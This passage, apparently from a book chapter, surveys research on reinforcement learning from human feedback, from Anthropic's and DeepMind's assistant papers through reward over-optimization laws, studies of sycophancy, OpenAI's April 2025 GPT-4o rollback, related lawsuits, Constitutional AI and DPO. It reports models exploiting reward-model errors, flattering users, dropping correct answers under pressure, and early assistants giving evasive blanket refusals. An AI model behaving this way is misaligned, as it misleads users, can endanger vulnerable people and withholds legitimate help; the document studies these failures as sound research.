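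OpenAI's researchers had trained labelers to apply the researchers' standard, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and selected them for the quality of their writing. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. About 20 people had produced some 80% of the data when the researchers began selecting whom to keep, so the resulting assistant reflected the common sense of a fairly small group.

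### Retraining every week

Bai and colleagues found a way to detect over-optimization without collecting new judgments. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one reward model while scoring it with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, and the gap grew, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against.

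The researchers blamed a shortage of comparisons between two very good replies. So about once a week for five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their latest models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch. This restored some of the protection that continuing feedback had given the 2017 agents.

To rule out the larger amount of data as the only reason for a policy's improvement, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only replies from the earliest model, and the other used an equal mixture from all stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. But the 22,000 comparisons gathered during the weekly retraining all concerned helpfulness, so they did not improve the data on harm.

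### When the two aims conflict

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted harmlessness choices much worse than chance, and vice versa.

Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores highly on red-teaming prompts. Training had therefore pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness could still improve a lot.

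Their data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from there, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom a good way to handle a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it. As a partial remedy, they used more helpfulness prompts in training.

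Larger reward models managed the conflict better. The researchers tested this by changing the weight λ in

loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but by only 1.5% for the largest. The finished assistant was very helpful, and much less harmful than a version trained only for helpfulness, though crowdworkers found the helpfulness-only version more helpful. Bai and colleagues also found that the helpfulness-only version was far easier to provoke into bad behavior, the problem that InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting had illustrated.

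### An alignment bonus

The first result in the paper's abstract is about standard language benchmarks, not helpfulness or harmlessness: "alignment training improves performance on almost all NLP evaluations". The tests covered general knowledge, science questions, predicting the last word of a passage and choosing a plausible continuation. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the models trained with human feedback beat their base models on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Bai and colleagues called this an alignment bonus. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse.

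The bonus depended on the prompt. Large models improved when the prompt contained no solved examples, but did about as well as before when it contained a few. This suggests that training helped them understand what a question required and added little knowledge, as in Scale AI's comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Similarly, human feedback made large models fine-tuned on Python code better at programming, even though the feedback data contained hardly any code, and a good prompt improved the same models slightly more.

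Anthropic found that the method improved test performance, while OpenAI had found that it reduced it. Model size does not explain the difference. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model was larger than any of Anthropic's, yet it needed pretraining text to avoid getting worse on HellaSwag, a test both companies used. Anthropic used no such text. It also skipped supervised training on labelers' demonstrations, a step that had caused part of OpenAI's loss. The heading "Essentially no cost to performance" in Anthropic's paper therefore describes results from the company's own training method and choice of tests.

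Another result bears on whether the training taught the models anything new. For much of each run, Bai and colleagues found that

gain in reward ≈ constant × √(KL divergence from the starting model)

Doubling the gain in reward required four times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The researchers explained this by considering a small change of size d in the policy. The reward rises roughly in proportion to d, while the KL divergence grows with d², so the reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. This relationship continued to hold during training, so most of the training apparently consisted of small changes. The researchers speculated that in this range, training may only make the model more likely to produce behavior it was already capable of.

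They concluded from the benchmarks that aligned models would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable" than base models, which left little reason to release a model without such training. They hoped they had shown that AI could become "safer and more useful at the same time". Leike and colleagues had set the condition in 2018 that alignment should not reduce performance, and Anthropic was now reporting that large models more than met it. *Constitutional AI*, a December 2022 paper on feedback from AI systems, summarized Anthropic's earlier experiments by naming better instruction following first and reduced harm second.

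Bai and colleagues were more cautious about honesty. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web addresses. In one test, the reward model scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than a reply admitting ignorance. They concluded that human feedback stops working once a model's errors are too subtle for people to notice. They also worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". For instance, the trained models were more positive than the underlying language models about every racial and religious group, but their gender biases closely matched.

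Bai and colleagues warned that AI as a whole could become less safe if companies guarded alignment as a competitive advantage. They proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data and sharing it openly, and they released their helpfulness comparisons.

### DeepMind's rules for Sparrow

In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that looked up answers with Google Search and displayed its evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) called it "more helpful, correct, and harmless" than versions of the same language model guided only by a prompt. They adapted these criteria from Askell and colleagues' "helpful, honest, and harmless", replacing "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

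Their main addition was to break good behavior down into 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Some participants chose the best of several replies. Others received a single rule and tried to get the chatbot to break it, then recorded whether it had. Separate reward models learned to predict the preferences and the rule violations. For each of Sparrow's replies, the researchers put the outputs on a common scale and added them:

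reward = preference score + average score across the rules

along with automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. Specific rules also directed people to problems they would otherwise have missed. Participants who were asked to provoke any kind of harm seldom thought of financial advice, even though the instructions listed it.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. When it gave evidence, participants judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning contributed little to the 78% figure. Sparrow generated eight candidate replies and used the reward models to choose among them, and a version with only supervised training reached 76% using the same procedure, a difference within the margin of error.

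Glaese and colleagues treated helpfulness and harmlessness as a trade-off and plotted one against the other. Their chatbot, Sparrow, did best on both when they combined reinforcement learning with choosing among eight replies. But the training did not help with rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare participants from upsetting material, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported answers that broke them. They also found that training could increase some biases that show up only across many answers, even as it made individual answers follow the rules better.

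Glaese and colleagues' paper stayed closer to the original reasons for the method than any other company document from this period. Much as Christiano and colleagues had in 2017, they started with a goal that no program can compute, in this case the goal of a conversation. They showed participants evidence to help them judge claims they could not have checked unaided, and suggested adding debate later. Geoffrey Irving, who had developed debate at OpenAI, was one of the researchers.

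### What GPT-4 gained and lost

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training improved results on "measures of factuality and adherence to desired behavior". "Desired behavior" could include following a user's request, refusing it, or keeping to a format. OpenAI named RLHF but gave no other details of the training, citing competition and safety.

OpenAI did not claim that human feedback improved GPT-4's exam performance. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. To find out where this ability came from, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions from a range of exams before and after RLHF. The model averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that most of its exam performance came from pretraining.

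Other researchers found that the released GPT-4 scored slightly lower than the base model on a sample of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, 2023).

| Part of the exam | Base model, no examples | Released model, no examples | Base model, five examples | Released model, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 84.9% | 80.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
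| Step 2 | 86.7% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Step 3 | 93.4% | 89.8% | 92.7% | 90.7% |

Without solved examples, the released model scored about four to five points lower on every part. With five examples, it tied on one part and scored about two points lower on the others. Anthropic found the reverse pattern, with large models gaining most when they had no examples.

OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and its API and asked labelers which model's reply the user would have preferred. The labelers chose GPT-4's reply over GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts. The two models had different base models, so this figure does not isolate the effect of human feedback. OpenAI had also removed prompts with sensitive or disallowed content, so the test left out most cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

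OpenAI also found that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. The base model had been well calibrated, meaning that the probability it gave to an answer was close to how often such answers were right. Askell and colleagues had included calibration in their definition of honesty, so by that definition GPT-4 became less honest in one respect while OpenAI was reporting that it had become more factual.

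### Two reward models for Llama 2

Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the chat versions as better at dialogue than other openly available chat models, and reported human ratings of their helpfulness and safety. Citing Anthropic's finding that the two goals can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Training used the safety score when a prompt was risky or a reply looked unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

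Touvron and colleagues also praised RLHF for saving time and money, and argued that people can usefully compare answers that are better than any they could write themselves. The 2017 paper had given much the same argument as a reason to develop the method, and Meta now used it to explain why the method worked. Other researchers adopted Meta's pairing of two aims; *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes Llama 2 as fine-tuned to come close to human preferences for "helpfulness and safety".

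### The benefits side by side

| Document | First benefit named | What the researchers measured | Helpfulness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2022 | Better scores on almost all language benchmarks | Benchmarks, crowdworkers' preferences, red teaming | Claimed together, with a measured conflict |
| Glaese and colleagues, DeepMind, September 2022 | More helpful, correct and harmless answers | Preferences, rule violations, support from evidence | Claimed together and plotted as a trade-off |
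| OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | Factuality and adherence to desired behavior | Exams before and after RLHF, factuality, preferences | Claimed together under "desired behavior" |
| Touvron and colleagues, Meta, July 2023 | Better dialogue than other open chat models | Benchmarks, human ratings of helpfulness and safety | Claimed together, with separate reward models |

None of the four put first learning how to supervise systems that people cannot judge unaided, the benefit that had mattered most to the originators' long-term plans. Bai and colleagues discussed it as a problem for later, and Glaese and colleagues took a small step towards it by displaying evidence. They measured safety mostly by whether a chatbot said things it should not.

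Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to sell shares to the public, on a web page that sums up its work as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic's filing treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter and mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, and that the company tries to sound like a normal one. This is one critic's reading, and a securities filing has a different purpose from a research paper, but the reading fits a definition of alignment under which much of the work is also product development.

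### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), researchers led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety argued that companies could easily present improvements in capability as advances in safety, which they called "safetywashing". They tested how easily this could happen by checking whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

They first combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

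| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two replies users prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

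For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two tests of human preference were about as closely tied to capability as capability tests are to one another. Their scores also rose with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could raise its "alignment" score by building a bigger model. TruthfulQA, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had used as evidence about truthfulness or honesty, was even more closely tied to capability. Measures of bias and sycophancy were not closely tied to it, so the criticism does not apply to every safety measure.

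Ren and colleagues also presented the argument that the field had reduced alignment to "business alignment", first by replacing human values with preferences, and then by replacing preferences in general with preferences about tasks such as summarizing, editing and completing code. They did not rely on this argument, because they considered verbal arguments on both sides unreliable and wanted researchers to measure correlations instead.

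Defenders of alignment research can answer that getting systems to do what people want has always been part of the problem. The boat that circled a lagoon was skilled enough but pursued the wrong goal, and in a sense GPT-3 did the same when it failed to follow instructions. One argument that Ren and colleagues list rests on a distinction between a system's capability and its "aimability", or how readily people can direct it towards a chosen goal. A very capable system that misinterprets its instructions could do great damage, so on this view a method that makes models follow instructions contributes to safety even if customers will also pay for it. Bai and colleagues were untroubled by the overlap and described aligned behavior as "just another capability", which larger models would naturally learn more easily.

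InstructGPT gives this reply some support, since labelers preferred its smallest version to a GPT-3 model with far more knowledge. The correlations do not contradict this, because Ren and colleagues calculated them across chat models that had already been through post-training. They show why one chat model beats another but are little evidence of what post-training adds. Even so, the researchers found that some of the best base models outscored many chat models on MT-Bench.

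Their strongest point is that if a model might follow ordinary instructions well and still fail when the stakes are high, testing it on ordinary instructions will not reveal the problem. And if better instruction following is enough to prevent such failures, companies will work on it anyway because it sells, so it needs no special support as safety research. Red teaming at Anthropic and rule-breaking tests at DeepMind came closer to measuring the dangerous cases than preference scores did. Both companies found that a model could become more helpful without becoming less harmful, which a single alignment score would have hidden.

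## Training on user approval and the problem of sycophancy

People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them or flatters them. A reward model that predicts their choices will score such answers highly, and a policy trained on that reward will produce more of them. This tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. It is another instance of the goal specification problem, because approval only roughly matches what is good for people. The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object was an early example of this mismatch.

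A reward learned from approval can fail because the reward model mispredicts what people would choose, or because it predicts correctly but people choose badly. Researchers have measured the first problem more precisely.

### The laws of over-optimization

OpenAI had to pay people to judge the 2020 summaries to find the point at which they began to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model instead of human judges. They called the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and used the gold model to measure whether the answers were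 actually improving.

They optimized either with PPO or with best-of-n selection, using the proxy to choose among n answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the average gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast the answers improve at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors then make them worse.

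The table shows one best-of-n curve with invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. A gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Drawing ten answers achieves most of the possible gain. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), here at about 150 answers. Drawing 400 times as many loses a third of the peak gain, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Whatever the values of a and b, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted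 the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Simple noise cannot explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus random error, and both varied equally, half of any increase in the proxy's score would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall.

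Larger proxies held up better, but they learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers suspected this depended on their settings. They also estimated the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of b × d × ln k. This estimate supports Anthropic's weekly retraining, but it assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage.

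One riddle in the paper shows both the problem and the limits of the experiment. The language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and its first ten attempts included the right answer, "A sponge". When the proxy chose from 100 attempts, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000 attempts, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The gold model was therefore an imperfect judge too, and the researchers acknowledged that their experiment left out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

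Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods also over-optimize, and that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits them.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much additional data helps. In its idealized model, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern well, but they again used a reward model in place of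 people.

### What people and reward models favor

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic studied the second problem, that people may choose badly, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (for Llama 2).

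All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers examined some of that feedback. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive a reply was. A statistical model used these features to predict which reply crowdworkers had preferred, with 71% accuracy. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

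The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user's mistake to replies that corrected it. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it scored detailed replies higher and the bare corrections explained nothing. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

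Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated the user's mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

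### When optimization makes it worse

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It starts from the ideal policy described earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For a prompt that contains a false belief, training increases agreement exactly when answers that agree with the belief get a larger average multiplier than answers that correct it.

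Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72, which raises the rate of agreement to 54%. If corrections score 0.1 higher instead, the rate falls to 14%. A model that initially agrees only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time after training that favored agreement, so a model that already corrects the claim almost every time is fairly well protected.

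Under the Bradley-Terry model, whether agreeing or correcting answers receive the higher reward depends on the average log-odds of labelers' choices between them. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the agreeing answer's chance of winning and its chance of losing. A few cases in which labelers firmly reject flattery can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative and the reward favors correction.

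Shapira and colleagues tested the theory by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection made a language model more sycophantic as n grew, and on the others it made the model less so.

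The researchers also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief is more likely to reward a reply that confirms it. They did not test this, but chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts, and those ratings are the cheapest feedback a chatbot company can collect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognized that this could endanger people's mental health.

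By then OpenAI was combining several reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change.

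OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI still released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial had much the same weakness as the training, because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2019.

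OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the problem quickly, and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In the longer account it added that it would

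- test for sycophancy before releases,
- let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good,
- take its testers' impressions more seriously, and
- invite some users to try new versions early.

Letting testers' doubts block a release addresses the specific mistake OpenAI made in April. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure than a quick rating, but it is still a form of approval. The GPT-4o update encouraged some of the behavior that Stiennon and colleagues had feared in 2020 from malicious actors, though OpenAI was apparently only trying to improve its product.

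### Measurements since then

Two studies from autumn 2026 cast doubt on the common view that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The table averages the results for the three models.

| Behavior | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
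|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Excessive validation and indirectness in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the final level of sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues that preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

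However, these models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers used direct alignment methods instead of PPO. Much of their SFT data also came from larger models that had gone through preference training. The small models may have learned sycophancy by imitating the larger ones, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, since a model should agree with a user who is right. For three sets of human choices, the paper measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries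 designed to capture diverse values.

The datasets differed most where agreeing with the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues would expect roughly this result. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged their own conversations, and for them the difference was only 3.4 points.

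Personalization had the largest effect the Meta researchers found. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Features that companies add to make assistants more useful can therefore increase sycophancy without further training.

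### Sycophancy in court

Several lawsuits against OpenAI concern this behavior. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026), an article in the Italian technology press, described the suit as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

Seven more lawsuits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that tracks corporate conduct and cites the Associated Press, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

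More lawsuits followed in 2026. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reported that a man with bipolar disorder had sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

These are allegations, and some concern much more than the update that OpenAI withdrew. The claim about internal warnings is about GPT-4o's original release in May 2024, almost a year before that update added thumbs-up ratings. To win, plaintiffs would also have to prove that the chatbot's behavior contributed to a particular person's injury or death, which can't be done with a benchmark.

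### Whether better data can fix it

Critics of RLHF think that some of its faults can't be fixed by improving the method itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and colleagues, separates these from faults that developers could fix that way. It lists labelers' carelessness as fixable, but not the fact that a policy can earn people's approval by misleading them. The paper recommends combining RLHF with other safeguards and having companies disclose how they use it.

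Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, raised a related concern in a 2026 talk called "What's next after RLHF?" According to a summary by the conference organizer, AI Engineer (2026), he argued that RLHF optimizes whatever preference signal it receives, which links the training objective to how products behave. He estimated that practically all use of language models involves models trained this way. He also criticized incentives that leave users with the inconvenience while businesses protect themselves from the consequences of a wrong action. Almeida still values ChatGPT as a product but objects to the choice of algorithm behind it.

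The reply is that these faults lie in the data and the mix of rewards, which developers can change. OpenAI's account supports this, since the company judged that its main reward signal had kept sycophancy in check until other changes weakened that signal. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic replies when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversations it was scoring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative labelers and rebalancing the data so that it does not reward agreement where users need correction. In their tests without personalization, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so a high rate is avoidable, at least on that benchmark.

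Shapira and colleagues propose the most direct remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but did not train a model with it. Developers would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer agrees with them. The researchers warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

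Developers can often meet those conditions for arithmetic or established medical facts, and the reply to the critics is convincing in those cases. It is weaker for deeply personal advice, which many people had begun to seek from ChatGPT, as OpenAI noted after the rollback. A developer can't look up whether someone should leave a job or a marriage. Writing a rule for when the chatbot should disagree would again require developers to specify a goal that people find hard to put into words, which human comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

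## Human preferences beside AI feedback and checkable answers

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, researchers at Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback in RLHF with a list of written rules. Over the next four years, developers also learned to train on comparisons without a reward model and to reward answers that a program can verify as correct. They still used human preferences, but for a narrower range of behavior.

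### Written principles in place of comparisons

Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned about harm from 44,000 human comparisons, which made it evasive. The method in *Constitutional AI* uses no human labels for harm. The researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The first stage is supervised. The researchers took a model that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The model usually complied. They then told it to criticize its reply using a principle picked at random, and to rewrite it. After four rounds for each prompt, they fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

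The second stage is RLHF with AI judgments of harm in place of human ones. The fine-tuned model writes two replies, and another language model, the judge, reads them alongside a principle and picks the less harmful one. If the judge gives reply A 70% and reply B 30%, the reward model is trained to predict 70% for A, which worked much better than treating every choice as certain. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

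Anthropic gave four reasons for the method:

- AI could help people supervise systems that match or exceed human ability, which had also been the purpose of amplification and recursive reward modeling.
- The assistant would explain why it refused a request instead of dodging it.
- Anyone can read a short list of principles, while nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.
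- Developers could change the objective without collecting new comparisons.

The researchers also warned that automating supervision further could hide how a system reaches its decisions.

Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, but the test favored it because the researchers had asked them to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones. The people who gave the older labels had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion, so the result partly reflects a change in what Anthropic wanted. It also illustrates the last reason on the list, since Anthropic could rewrite a principle immediately, while models trained on the old comparisons would still learn to be evasive.

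Over-optimization remained a problem. Models trained for too long became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Training also still relied on human preferences, because people had supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness, including those used to train the model that wrote the first drafts.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

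The next change was to drop the reward model but keep the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can be trained directly on comparisons, with the same objective as RLHF.

Their derivation starts from the formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

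where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, so the formula is hard to use as it stands. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. The loss for one comparison is then

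loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(better) / π₀(better) ) − β ln( π(worse) / π₀(worse) ) )

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the better answer four times as probable as it was and the worse answer half as probable. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (ln 4 − ln 0.5), or 0.21. The predicted chance that a person prefers the better answer rises to 55%, and the loss falls to 0.59. Training makes the largest adjustments for pairs the policy has in the wrong order.

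Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much easier to run than PPO. PPO needs a reward model and usually a value network, and it has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, and it can train on an existing set of comparisons, much as supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable.

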